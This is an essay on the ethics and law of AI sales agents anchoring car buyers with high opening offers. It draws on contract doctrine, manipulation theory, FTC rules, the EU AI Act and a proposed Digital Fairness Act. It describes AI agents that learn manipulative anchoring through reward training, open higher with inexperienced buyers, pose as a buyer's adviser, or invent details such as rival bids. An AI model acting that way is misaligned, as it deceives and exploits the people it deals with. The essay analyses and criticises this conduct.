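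The agent's greater knowledge makes no difference in case F as described, since anyone with a negotiation manual could have picked $12,000. It would matter if the agent chose a different opening for each buyer. Suppose a fixed opening of $12,000 costs each of 50 inexperienced buyers $1,200 and each of 50 experienced buyers $200, for an average of $700. An agent that could tell them apart might open lower with the experienced buyers, who might otherwise leave, and higher with the inexperienced ones. If the experienced buyers then lost nothing and the inexperienced ones lost $1,400 each, the average would still be $700, but the inexperienced buyers, who are least able to protect themselves, would bear the whole loss.

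The experiments so far don't show whether an agent can do this to people, but some firms already gather related knowledge. The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* mentions American retailers that use AI for "surveillance pricing", which means finding out which customers will stay or leave at a given price. These retailers are looking for a customer's limit, whereas an anchor changes her judgment.

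### News of a peace treaty

People often profit from knowing more than the other side, and much of the time nobody objects. The best-known legal example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817). Organ, a New Orleans merchant, was negotiating to buy 111 hogsheads of tobacco while a wartime blockade restricted the city's trade. Early one Sunday in 1815, he learned that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty. The man who told him had a one-third interest in the profits of the purchase.

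Organ called on the sellers soon after sunrise, before they had heard about the treaty. One of them, Girault, asked whether there was any news that might raise the price. The record doesn't show whether or how Organ answered. He bought the tobacco for about $7,500. A handbill announced the treaty that morning, and the tobacco's value rose by 30% to 50%, or roughly $2,300 to $3,800.

It is unclear how the dispute finally ended, but the U.S. Supreme Court's statement of principle became influential. The Court said a buyer doesn't have to volunteer outside facts that affect the price, and it thought a contrary rule would be hard to limit where the information is "equally accessible to both". Each side must still avoid saying anything "tending to impose upon the other".

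The official report of the case prints an older discussion of the same argument by the French jurist Pothier, who retells Cicero's story of a merchant bringing corn to Rhodes during a famine. The merchant knows that many more ships are about to arrive. The Stoic philosopher Diogenes thought the merchant could keep quiet and sell at the current price, while Antipater thought this was contrary to good faith. Pothier was stricter about defects in the thing sold, because a seller who hides them knows better than the buyer what they are both agreeing to.

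These people were all arguing about facts concerning goods or markets. Wonnell (1991), in *The Structure of a General Theory of Nondisclosure*, observes that nondisclosure cases have often depended on whether the silent party was buying or selling, and on whether the fact was intrinsic or extrinsic to the goods. Knowledge of anchoring fits awkwardly into that scheme because it concerns how the buyer will judge the car and the market for cars, not the car or the market itself.

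### Knowledge of goods and knowledge of errors

Kronman's *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (1978) gives an influential defence of profiting from silence. As Borden (2008) explains in *Mistake and Disclosure in a Model of Two-Sided Informational Inputs*, Kronman argued that the law should not make a buyer reveal what he has learned about a good through a deliberate search.

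Suppose a company spends $50,000 on surveys and finds $1 million worth of copper under a field that a farmer is selling for $200,000. If the company had to tell the farmer, he would raise his price, and the company would gain little from the surveys it paid for. It would then have no reason to look for copper elsewhere. *Mistake in Contract* describes the informed farmer as a free rider because he profits from research that somebody else paid for.

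The argument depends on how people get information and what the information is good for. *Exposure to the unexpected* reaches a similar result with a formal model. In that model, compulsory disclosure is always best for information acquired by chance, but it is best for information gathered on purpose only under strong conditions.

Kronman's argument gives little support to the seller in case B or the agent in case F. Psychologists have already published the research on anchoring, and they would keep studying it even if sellers stopped using it on unaware buyers. A firm that pays for software to profile each buyer has deliberately searched for information, so it is closer to the surveyor. But what it learns about a buyer's errors doesn't put the car to better use.

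Unlike an anchor, superior knowledge can increase the total gain from a sale. The car is worth $7,000 to the seller and $10,000 to the buyer, so a sale creates $3,000 of value at any price. If the seller knows that its towing equipment makes it worth $11,000 to a caravan owner, he can sell it to her instead and create another $1,000. An anchor only moves $700 from one person to another.

Anchoring can also destroy value. Suppose the car is worth $7,000 to the seller, and another buyer would pay at most $6,800. If the anchor raises her limit to $7,300 and she buys the car for $7,100, it has gone to someone who, before the anchor, valued it at $200 less than the seller did.

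However, the defence applies to information that helps people put goods to better use, whether it is about the goods or about someone's mind. Organ's knowledge was about tobacco, but the news became public so soon that his early purchase probably did little to get the tobacco where people wanted it. An agent's knowledge of a buyer can be useful, for example if the agent works out from her messages that she drives eighty miles a day and suggests a more economical car. Knowledge of a counterpart's mistakes seldom helps in this way when the aim is only to get a higher price.

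Courts have been fairly unsympathetic to people who profit from a counterpart's slips. Borden describes cases in which courts released builders from bids that were too low because of an arithmetic or copying error. The seller in case B has a weaker claim than the customers in those cases, since he also causes the error. *Mistake in Contract* similarly distinguishes mistakes that one party leaves uncorrected from those that the party induces by misrepresentation. The seller causes the error too, though with an asking price rather than a misrepresentation.

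Kronman's defence of silence doesn't cover anchoring, whether a person or an AI agent picks the number. That gap is therefore no reason to judge the two differently.

### The experienced dealer

The distinction is harder to apply to a car dealer with thirty years' experience. He can hear a worn clutch and tell which customers will take a first price seriously, and he learned both by selling cars. If people accept his advantage over a beginner, it may seem unfair to object to an AI agent's.

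But they don't have to accept every way he uses it. If he opens at $12,000 because he can see that a customer has never haggled, he is doing what the seller in case B does, and his experience doesn't excuse it. But when he notices the worn clutch in a car he is buying and offers less, his knowledge helps set a sensible price.

A human car salesman probably couldn't say how much of a $12,000 asking price came from what he knew about the car and how much from what he knew about the customer. With an AI agent, a developer can often find out by running it twice, once with only the car's details and once with the buyer's messages as well. If the opening price rises from $11,000 to $12,400 when the messages show that this is the buyer's first car, the agent added $1,400 because of what it learned about her.

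A rule against using a buyer's inexperience to set the opening price might therefore work for agents even if it can't work for dealers. That is a reason to expect more of the people who build agents, but it doesn't show that dealers who do the same thing behave any better.

### Comparable means

Two people who haggle have much the same weaknesses. The seller can anchor the buyer, but her $4,000 counteroffer may anchor him too. If she later discovers what he did, she can warn her friends, refuse to deal with him again, or use the tactic herself the next time she sells something.

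The Court's remark about equally accessible information suggests why this matters. According to *Uncovering the Secrets of the Common Law*, the legal scholar Scheppele asks which rules people would choose if they didn't know which side of a deal they would be on. She predicts that courts will require disclosure of deep secrets, which the other side doesn't suspect exist. She expects courts to require disclosure of shallow secrets, where the other side suspects there is something to find out, only if the two sides started from such different positions that they didn't have an equal chance of discovering the fact.

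Girault asked about news, so Organ's secret was shallow. The purpose of the $12,000 is a deep secret to the buyer in case B, because she has never heard of the tactic and has no reason to ask about it. This is equally true in case F, but the difference in starting positions could make case F worse.

An agent can bargain all day without getting tired or embarrassed, and its developers can compare the results of thousands of sales. The buyer sees only her own sale and may not buy another car for ten years. She can refuse to deal with that agent again, but she might unknowingly encounter it under another firm's name.

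One reply is that models are susceptible to anchors too, as the simulated negotiations suggest. But a developer can have separate software calculate a minimum price from recent sales and stop the agent from going below it, while the buyer can't remove her own bias that way. The other reply is that the buyer has a small advantage, because she may find it easier to make an insultingly low offer to a machine.

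The better reply is that she may have an agent of her own. The Business Times columnist describes an AI agent from Meta that found a cheaper internet plan and offered to phone the provider and ask for the retention team. If each side has a capable agent, both people can form an estimate before hearing the opening price. Case F could then be easier to defend than case B, where the buyer bargains alone.

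That depends on the agents being comparable. In Anthropic's market, people with the weaker model got worse prices and didn't seem to notice, so having an agent doesn't guarantee an equal contest. Protection also costs money. If 100,000 buyers each paid $20 for an agent to resist anchors, they would spend $2 million only to prevent a transfer from buyers to sellers. Similarly, *Mistake in Contract* mentions that enforcing mistaken contracts may lead people to take excessive precautions against mistakes.

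### One policy and 100,000 sales

A buyer has no stronger complaint against an agent because it did the same thing to other buyers. If an agent gains $700 from each of 100,000 buyers, it gains $70 million in total. Together, 1,000 human sellers who each made 100 such sales would gain the same amount, and each buyer would lose $700 in either case.

However, whoever set the agent's policy is responsible for $70 million, while no human seller took more than $70,000. We judge a shopkeeper who rigs his scales by the total he takes from his customers, even if each loses only a few cents.

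It also matters who receives the money. If the agent works for 100,000 private sellers who buy cars about as often as they sell them, they may recover as sellers much of what they lose as buyers. If it works for one chain of dealers, the money goes only from buyers to the chain.

Scale can also make each sale worse for the buyer. Suppose that cars like this one would sell for $8,200 without anchoring, and that agents now sell 30% of them at $8,900. The average price becomes

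0.3 × $8,900 + 0.7 × $8,200 = $8,410

A careful buyer who looks up recent prices will then start $210 too high. This check is her best protection against the anchor, but it works less well because the agents have already anchored other buyers. A single human seller could hardly have that effect.

A widely used agent may also change what buyers infer from an opening price. Buyers in the earlier example allowed for $3,000 of inflation, so a seller who thought his car was worth $8,000 had to ask $11,000 to convey that. If agents regularly ask more and buyers learn to allow for $4,000, he will have to ask $12,000 to convey the same $8,000 valuation.

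If a firm's agent helped make extreme openings normal, the firm couldn't then cite that as an excuse. The firm would have largely created the practice, and buyers might have had no chance to object to it.

Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), also worry about the scale of people's contact with algorithms. They add that people who discover that an online system has manipulated them may feel only confused or tired, whereas they would usually know whom to be angry with if a person had done it. The car buyer might not know whether to blame the seller, the firm that runs the agent or the company that trained the model.

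One advantage of a single policy is that a firm can use one software change to stop its agent from anchoring the next 100,000 unaware buyers. Persuading 1,000 private sellers to stop would be much harder.

### An agent that intends nothing

The seller in case B picks $12,000 in order to raise the buyer's estimate. An agent could learn to ask $12,000 without that aim. Suppose its developers reward it for a high final price and let it try openings between $9,000 and $13,000. Openings near $9,000 lead to an average final price of $8,200, and openings near $12,000 lead to $8,900. Training makes the more profitable openings more frequent, so the agent ends up asking $12,000. It can learn this without representing a bias, or even the buyer's estimate.

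Agents built on language models may be different, since their training text probably includes advice on negotiation. Such an agent might be able to explain anchoring if asked, but that wouldn't prove it used this knowledge to choose the price.

Accounts that require an intention to lead someone astray would treat the reward-trained agent like the hopeful seller in case A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people will find this unappealing, but that many also dislike dropping any requirement about the influencer's state of mind. Jongepier and Klenk's volume, for example, attributes to Amanda and Noel Sharkey the outcome-based view that a technology deceives people if they end up with false ideas, whatever anyone intended. Applied to people, this view would make the hopeful seller a deceiver.

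In the same volume, Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson offer a condition for manipulation that doesn't require intention. They imagine a superstitious woman, Jane, who mistakes a streak of mud for a crack in the pavement and becomes anxious about stepping on it. The mud gives her a false belief and an unwarranted fear, but it doesn't manipulate her. They suggest that an influence is manipulation only if it is there partly because it tends to affect people that way. An advertisement that an algorithm shows because it is likely to get a click meets this condition, but the mud doesn't, since its tendency to frighten people played no part in how it got onto the pavement.

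Unlike the seller who asks $12,000 because he hopes to get it, the agent asks that much because of what worked on earlier buyers. But if high openings worked on those buyers only by leaving more room for concessions, the agent's opening wouldn't be manipulation by anchoring.

Developers could investigate this by training a copy of the agent against simulated buyers whose estimates never change. If the copy still learned to open at $12,000, the extra room to come down would probably be enough to explain the price. If it learned to open at $11,000 instead, the original agent probably adds the last $1,000 because of its effect on buyers' estimates. This question was hard to answer about a human seller with mixed motives, but developers can at least run the experiment on software.

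The condition may cover too much. Suppose a seller always asks for 50% more than he hopes to get because his father did, and the family kept the habit because it made money by misleading buyers. The effect on buyers then partly explains why he opens high, although he has never thought about it. Pepp and colleagues offer only a necessary condition, so meeting it doesn't make him a manipulator. But if we combine it with an account like Barnhill's, which is based only on the influence, he may well be one, and so may many traditional hagglers.

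They can accept this more easily than most because they are also asking which concept of manipulation would be most useful. They think one purpose of the concept is to identify what repeatedly misleads people so that we can stop it. An agent that anchors thousands of buyers is a good candidate, and we can regulate it without settling whether it has a mind.

Sven Nyholm, also in Jongepier and Klenk's volume, doubts that current technologies have the kind of moral agency that the vice of manipulativeness requires. He thinks they can still treat people in a "manipulation-like" way, or belong to a human-machine team that manipulates people. The sales agent may haggle without supervision, but people chose its goal, watch its results and decide whether to keep using it.

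This works well if somebody on the team knows what the agent is doing. If the firm's managers see that high openings bring in an extra $700 from unaware buyers and keep the policy for that reason, they have the same aim as the seller in case B. It works less well if nobody has looked, because the team then has a profitable habit that none of its members understands.

Klenk's account covers that case more easily, since an agent trained solely on price has no regard for whether its methods reveal reasons to the buyer. Klenk also considers the target's side, imagining a version of *Othello* in which Iago is a cyborg. He argues that this would not change what is wrong with Othello's belief. Similarly, the buyer's $8,900 estimate contains the same error whoever picked the number. But Klenk thinks an injustice must explain the belief, so we still have to ask what someone owed the buyer.

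The encyclopedia also describes the view that an algorithm can be manipulative because its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways, even if nobody meant it to. For a sales agent, reasonable care could include checking whether inexperienced buyers pay more, and whether the agent still opens high after training against buyers whose estimates don't change in response to offers.

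A firm might prefer to skip these checks so that it could claim ignorance. Baron's point about recklessness rules out that excuse, because a firm that rewards an agent only for price, and avoids finding out how it gets that price, is reckless about the means. The private seller who uses the agent may be innocent, since he only asked for a good deal. He receives the $700, but the people who chose the reward and could have tested its effects deserve most of the blame.

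### What the agent owes the seller

The seller has a legitimate complaint if the agent doesn't try to get him a good price. If the developers had made it go easy on buyers without telling him, he would lose money. He may need the money more than the buyer does, and he picked the agent because he is bad at haggling.

But the seller is entitled only to a faithful effort by acceptable means, even if other methods would get a higher price. If he would wrong an unaware buyer by anchoring her himself, getting an agent to do it doesn't make it acceptable. If Gibert is right that the anchor infringes none of the buyer's rights, the seller has a much better case for insisting on it.

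Giving up the anchor may not cost him much. He can still ask $11,000 to allow for the discount that buyers expect. At the rate from the wheel experiment, cutting the opening price by $1,000 would lower the buyer's estimate by about $360, and the agent could try to recover some of that by conceding less. If the agent won't ask more than $11,000, it should say so before he hires it, so that he can choose another agent or sell the car himself.

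The agent also has to make clear to the buyer that it works for the seller. She may use a similar AI system every day for advice. If the seller's agent first offers to help her find the right car at a fair price, she could easily take $12,000 as a valuation. By Greenspan's test, that is more like a friend's bad advice than a stranger's high price. Scheppele also expects courts to protect confidential relationships. Posing as the buyer's adviser is therefore worse than opening with a high price.

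### Openings that both sides could accept

Announcing the tactic, as in case E, would probably satisfy the seller because much of the anchor's effect may remain. For the same reason, the announcement helps the buyer less. *Taking Information Seriously* adds that disclosure can distract people from more important information. For example, a buyer who reads a long explanation of cognitive bias may forget to ask about the rust.

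A shorter notice might do more good. Borden recommends a "Word to the Wise" rule for deals in which both sides have invested in information. It requires a minimal truthful disclosure but not full disclosure. He contrasts it with Levmore's proposal that the law should let an informed buyer lie to protect the value of his search. A sales agent could say that its opening price is a bargaining position and not an estimate of the car's value. That would correct a buyer who had taken $12,000 as an honest opinion, and the seller could still keep his limit secret.

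If the buyer asks, as Girault did, whether there is something she should know, the agent could decline to discuss its strategy. It shouldn't tell her that such cars are worth $12,000. Levmore's argument wouldn't excuse that lie, because the agent has no costly and useful discovery to protect.

Giving reasons for an asking price may help the buyer less than it appears to. A language model can quickly produce reasons for almost any price, and if it mentions only a car's new tyres and low mileage, it may strengthen the anchor. The reasons are useful to the buyer if the price depends on them. A developer can check this by removing the new tyres from the car's description. If the agent still asks $12,000 and gives another reason, the price did not depend on the tyres.

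The most promising option is to give an honest market range alongside the asking price. Suppose the agent says that similar cars recently sold for $7,500 to $8,500 and that the seller is asking $11,000. If the buyer treats the middle of the range as a signal with a standard deviation of $500, compared with $1,000 for her own estimate, it should get a weight of

1,000² / (1,000² + 500²) = 0.8

Even if the anchor had already raised her estimate to $8,900, she should then reduce it by 0.8 × $900 = $720, to $8,180. Real buyers wouldn't do this calculation, and the $11,000 asking price might still affect them. But the range gives them something else to think about, which a warning alone doesn't.

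The seller loses most of the benefit of the anchor, but he can still hold out for $9,000 and point out that the buyer needs a car this week. The price range must come from a fair sample, since an agent that picked the five most expensive sales would still be anchoring the buyer, only less obviously. As agents handle more sales, the range should also account for how their own high opening offers have affected recent prices.

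### What each difference changes

An AI agent's anchoring is morally equivalent to that of the seller in case B if the agent makes everyone the same opening offer and somebody behind it wants the anchoring effect. An agent that looks for inexperienced buyers does something worse, while two well-matched agents may do nothing wrong by anchoring each other.

| Difference from case B | Kind of act | How wrong it is | Number of people affected |
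|---|---|---|---|
| The agent knows more but opens the same way | Same | Same | Same |
| It opens higher with inexperienced buyers | Same | Worse, since the loss falls on those least able to resist | Possibly fewer, with larger losses |
| The buyer has no comparable means | Same | Worse, though a capable agent of her own could reverse this | Same |
| One policy covers 100,000 sales | Same | The same for each buyer, unless it distorts market prices; worse for whoever set the policy | Many more |
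| Nobody intended the anchor | Disputed: Pepp and colleagues and Klenk can still count it as manipulation | Less blame, unless somebody should have checked | Same |
| The agent poses as the buyer's adviser | Different: it misleads her about its role | Worse | Same |
| The agent owes loyalty to the seller | Same | No excuse if the tactic wrongs the buyer | Same |

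## What law, professional codes and developers' rules permit

Most of the law on bargaining concerns false statements. It applies easily to the invented rival bid in case D but is much less useful against the open, calculated $12,000 figure in cases B and F. Rules that account for a buyer's cognitive biases are newer, mostly European, and apply mainly to businesses. Some of the strictest rules come from the companies that develop AI models, though a buyer can't enforce them.

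### Misrepresentation and unfair terms

American contract law lets a buyer undo a sale if a misrepresentation led her to agree to it and she was justified in relying on it. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the case law, defines a misrepresentation as an assertion that doesn't fit the facts. A seller who names an asking price asserts only that he would sell for that amount. In case B this is true, so there is no misrepresentation, and the law rarely makes a seller explain how he chose his price.

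He is fairly safe even if he adds that the car is worth every penny. Courts treat such talk as puffery, praise that a sensible buyer wouldn't rely on. But the Restatement makes exceptions for listeners who reasonably believe that the speaker has special skill or objectivity, and for those who are unusually susceptible to that kind of statement. The first exception could matter in case F, because a buyer might reasonably think that software with access to thousands of sale prices has special skill in valuing cars. "This car is worth $12,000" may therefore be riskier coming from an agent than from the car's owner, but a bare offer is no riskier.

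In case D, the buyer has a good claim if the lie led her to pay more. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had obtained a higher rent by falsely saying that someone else had offered $10,000 a year. Whether a rival offer exists is a question of fact, so the landlord couldn't defend the statement as an opinion.

An AI agent might invent a rival bid without anyone telling it to. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* notes that an agent in Project Deal made up a detail in at least one exchange, and asks whether the user, the deploying firm or the developer should be responsible for such losses. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia faced a similar question in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It held the airline liable for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer about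 bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but a car dealer whose agent invented a bid would risk the same result.

A court can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract. Unconscionability usually requires that one side had no meaningful choice and that the terms unreasonably favour the other. In *Jones v. Star Credit Corp.* (1969), a New York couple on welfare had agreed to pay $900, before credit charges, for a freezer worth at most $300. The judge let them keep the freezer for the roughly $620 they had already paid.

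That price was three times the freezer's value. The car buyer who pays $8,900 for an $8,000 car has overpaid by about 11%, and she could have walked away. At three times its value, the car would cost $24,000, which she would not pay with or without an anchor. Contract law therefore does not invalidate the sales in cases B and F.

### The rule for lawyers

Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. The official comment allows some bluffing, because under "generally accepted conventions in negotiation", estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact.

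The Association's ethics committee said in 2006 that a lawyer may understate how much a client is willing to concede, but that an employer's lawyer may not tell a union that a benefit would cost $100 per employee when he knows it would cost $20.

A lawyer who opens at $12,000 to anchor the other side is well within this rule. He may even say that he values the car at $12,000. An invented bid is different because it is a claim about what a third person has done, and the comment doesn't list such claims among the conventional exceptions.

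The comment states the accepted-practice defence as a professional rule, and is just as weak when a private car buyer doesn't know the conventions. The word "ordinarily" allows an exception for her. Rule 4.3 also gives people without a lawyer some protection, since a lawyer may not state or imply to them that he is disinterested. But neither rule requires him to warn her about anchoring.

If the lawyer has an AI agent negotiate for him and it invents a bid, he may not have broken Rule 4.1, because he didn't knowingly make the false statement. He could still have breached his duty to supervise. The ethics committee's 2024 opinion on generative AI applied lawyers' existing supervisory duties to these tools.

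### Prices that exist only for comparison

American rules on retail discounts come closer to regulating anchors. The Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Against Deceptive Pricing* describe a retailer who normally sells a pen for $7.50 but asks $10 for a few days, expecting to sell almost none. He then advertises that the pens were $10 and are now only $7.50. Each statement is true in a narrow sense, but the Commission calls the bargain false because he set the $10 price only to make $7.50 look cheap.

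A former price can be genuine even if nobody paid it, but the retailer must have offered the pen openly and in good faith at that price for a reasonably substantial period, and not to create a misleading comparison. Two retailers could therefore ask $10 for the same few weeks, and only the one who did it for the comparison would be deceiving anyone. Whether a price is lawful can thus depend on why the seller chose it, and cases A and B differ in much the same way.

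Much of the enforcement has come through state law and private lawsuits. California forbids a store to advertise a former price unless it was the prevailing market price within the previous three months. In *Spann v. J.C. Penney*, a shopper said that she bought blouses for $17.99 each because the store listed their original price as $30, and that they had not cost more than $17.99 during the previous three months. A federal judge let her sue on behalf of other customers in 2015, and J.C. Penney agreed to a $50 million settlement later that year without admitting wrongdoing. The court therefore made no final ruling on whether the $30 price was deceptive.

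The car seller's $12,000 has a similar effect to the $30 price, but he doesn't claim that the car used to sell for $12,000 or that other people pay that much. When he comes down to $8,900 and calls it $3,100 off, the buyer knows that the discount is from the seller's first offer. If the seller claimed to have turned down $12,000 last month, he would be lying, much as in case D.

The Commission can also act against unfair business practices that involve no false statement. It must show a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Under its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial, so the harm from an agent that took $700 from each of 100,000 buyers could meet that part of the test. The firm would reply that the buyers could have looked up prices, and the Commission could answer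 that people don't take precautions against an influence they have never heard of. A case based on opening offers alone would be ambitious, and it wouldn't help someone buying from a private individual.

### The average European consumer

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers traders, and anyone acting for them, when they deal with consumers. It doesn't cover a private person selling his own car, so from here on the seller is assumed to be a dealer.

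The directive, as quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Compass Banca SpA contre Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2024), bans a practice if it is contrary to professional diligence and materially distorts the economic behaviour of the average consumer. Material distortion means appreciably impairing the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she wouldn't have made otherwise. This includes decisions about the terms of a purchase, so a buyer who would have bought the car anyway can still complain that she agreed to $8,900 instead of $8,200.

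Case D is again easy to decide, because the directive bans false information that affects a consumer's decision. Its blacklist of practices that are always unfair also includes giving materially inaccurate information about market conditions to get someone to buy on worse terms than normal. An invented bid for a car plausibly counts as such information.

Case B depends on how rational the average consumer is assumed to be. In *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) describe the first case in which a national court directly asked the Court of Justice about this. The Italian lender Compass Banca had offered borrowers personal loans together with unrelated insurance, and they signed both contracts at the same time. The insurance was optional, but the Italian competition authority argued that the presentation made the two look inseparable. It called this "framing", found the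 practice aggressive and fined the company €4.7 million. It had also wanted a seven-day gap between the two signatures.

The Court kept the traditional standard of a consumer who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, but held that such a consumer can still have cognitive biases. The risk of a bias isn't enough to make a practice unfair. An authority must also show that, in the particular circumstances, the practice could affect a reasonable consumer's consent enough to materially distort her behaviour. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a high threshold and expect national courts to apply it differently.

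The Court also limited the use of the rules on aggressive practices, which require harassment, coercion or undue influence. It held that framing doesn't by itself involve the pressure needed for undue influence (*Who is the average consumer?*, Recent developments in European Consumer Law, 2024). A single high offer doesn't involve that pressure either. The Court left open whether the loan offer was misleading, since borrowers could have thought they had to buy the insurance. A buyer who takes $12,000 as the dealer's honest valuation might make a similar argument, but it is weaker if she knows that dealers inflate their prices.

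Anchoring fits the Court's idea of a bias that reasonable people have. Estate agents showed it when valuing a house they had inspected, so a dealer can't dismiss it as a problem for the gullible. The buyer will find it harder to show a breach of professional diligence, which the directive judges by honest market practice or good faith in the trader's field. The dealer will point out that everyone opens high. A critic can answer that good faith doesn't include choosing a number to distort someone's estimate, but Compass Banca doesn't settle that dispute.

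Case F could be easier to prove than case B because the firm may have better records. A human dealer who has always opened high leaves little evidence of how his openings affect customers. A firm that has tried openings of $9,000 and $12,000 on randomly chosen buyers may have recorded exactly how much more the second group paid. Those records wouldn't prove that anchoring caused the difference, but they would give an authority much more evidence than it has against the dealer.

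### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act applies to case F but not to case B. It bans AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. All the conditions must be met, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and that the Commission's guidance on it isn't binding. That guidance, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), first appeared on 4 February, and the final version dates from July. The Act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of deployers, but it would still cover a company that supplies private sellers with a bargaining agent.

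The EU AI Act's ban first requires that the agent use a technique that is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 24* gives the guidelines' definition of a subliminal technique as one that can influence a person who remains unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects. An anchor seems to meet the part about effects, because the buyer doesn't know how far it has moved her estimate. But the Act itself refers to techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", and the buyer consciously hears the $12,000 figure.

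"Purposefully manipulative" fits better. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the guidelines apply the phrase to techniques that exploit cognitive biases. A recital, a passage in the preamble that helps courts interpret the Act, also mentions techniques that people may be unable to resist even when aware of them. The ban might therefore still cover an agent that announces the tactic, as in case E.

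Lawyers disagree about how much intent the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation requires. Privacy World reads the guidelines as requiring the provider or deployer to intend significant harm when the technique is purposefully manipulative. DLA Piper (2025) reads the draft guidelines as requiring only that the system use such techniques, not that any human intend to deceive. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that lawmakers widened the original proposal to cover systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if nobody intended it.

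The Act's wording favours the broader reading, at least for the distortion, because it refers to an "objective" or an "effect". If a firm's agent learned to make high opening offers because it was rewarded on price, the firm couldn't defend itself simply by saying that nobody had planned to distort anyone's behaviour. It could still argue that the technique wasn't *purposefully* manipulative.

The agent must also materially distort the buyer's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, and she must make a decision she otherwise wouldn't have made. This test is close to the one in the consumer directive. A $700 overpayment could satisfy it if someone can prove that a distorted estimate caused the overpayment.

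The claim probably fails on the last condition, significant harm. The recital refers to sufficiently important adverse effects on health or financial interests. A buyer who pays $8,900 for a car she would have bought at $10,000 has lost money, but few people would call the loss significant harm. The Act also mentions harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator could try to count the $70 million lost by 100,000 buyers. I doubt this would succeed on its own, because the same recital protects common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with other law, and high opening prices are very common.

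Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting certain vulnerabilities by any technique. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* lists them as those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Never having haggled isn't on the list, and needing a car this week probably isn't either. An agent that raised its opening price after a buyer mentioned her debts would be much closer to the ban. The ban still requires significant harm, but losing $1,400 is more serious for someone who can't pay her rent.

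An agent that invents a rival bid would be using a deceptive technique, but it may not breach Article 5 if the loss is small, because the harm might not be significant. The older consumer directive would prohibit the lie regardless of how much harm it did.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It isn't law yet, and Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) gives no timetable for its adoption. The Act would turn the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive into a directly applicable regulation and add rules for digital markets. The Act's title is misleading because its general rules would also cover offline sales (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026).

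Article 10 would forbid traders to design or operate online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that similar wording in an existing law covers only online platforms, whereas this ban would apply to every trader with an online interface. If a dealer's agent haggles in a chat window, a court could well treat the window as an interface and the agent's offers as part of how the dealer operates it.

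This would be a lower threshold than the AI Act's, since Article 10 mentions neither significant harm nor intent. It would also treat cases B and F differently, because a dealer's agent that names $12,000 in a chat window could break Article 10, while a salesman who says the same number across a desk would face only the general test. Much would depend on how courts understood "manipulate", and philosophers offer them many competing definitions.

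The EU's draft Digital Fairness Act lists interface designs that would always count as unfair, including misleading price comparisons and false claims about a product's availability or popularity (Legal 500, *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). An invented rival bid looks much like a false claim of popularity. A high asking price without a comparison isn't on the list, although the Commission could add to it.

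Article 13 would restrict prices based on a profile of the buyer. A trader couldn't use such a price if it was reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knew with reasonable certainty that the buyer was a minor or vulnerable. Vulnerability could come from credulity or personal circumstances, so the rule could apply to an agent that asks inexperienced buyers for more money. But a court would first have to decide whether an opening offer that the trader expects the buyer to refuse counts as a price. Traders also wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out who is vulnerable, so the rule might not cover a firm that never checked which buyers its agent overcharged.

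William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes further rules for agents that make contracts on a consumer's behalf. A buyer could choose to confirm every purchase or let the agent act alone within limits such as a maximum price. If the agent's provider had a conflict of interest, such as commission from a dealer, the agent would have to disclose it and get the buyer's approval. These rules could help her get an agent that resists the dealer's opening offer, though they wouldn't directly restrict the offer itself. A maximum price she set before bargaining would also stop an anchor from raising her limit.

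The proposal doesn't settle whether a dealer may anchor the buyer's agent instead of the buyer. Article 10 is about manipulating consumers, and William Fry notes that it doesn't mention merchants who manipulate an agent. Whether the general rules apply would depend on whether the agent's decision counts as the consumer's own.

### The case for more law

Hanson and Kysar made the best-known argument for stronger rules in *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* (1999). They thought competition pushes firms to exploit consumers' mistakes when those mistakes are predictable. Firms that do so can take business from firms that don't, so the practice spreads even if no manager has heard of cognitive biases. They called this market manipulation and, as Hinrichs and De Hert summarise, considered it an inevitable market failure. Ryan Calo extended the idea to digital markets in 2013, arguing that technology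 would make it easier for firms to find and exploit each person's departures from rational choice.

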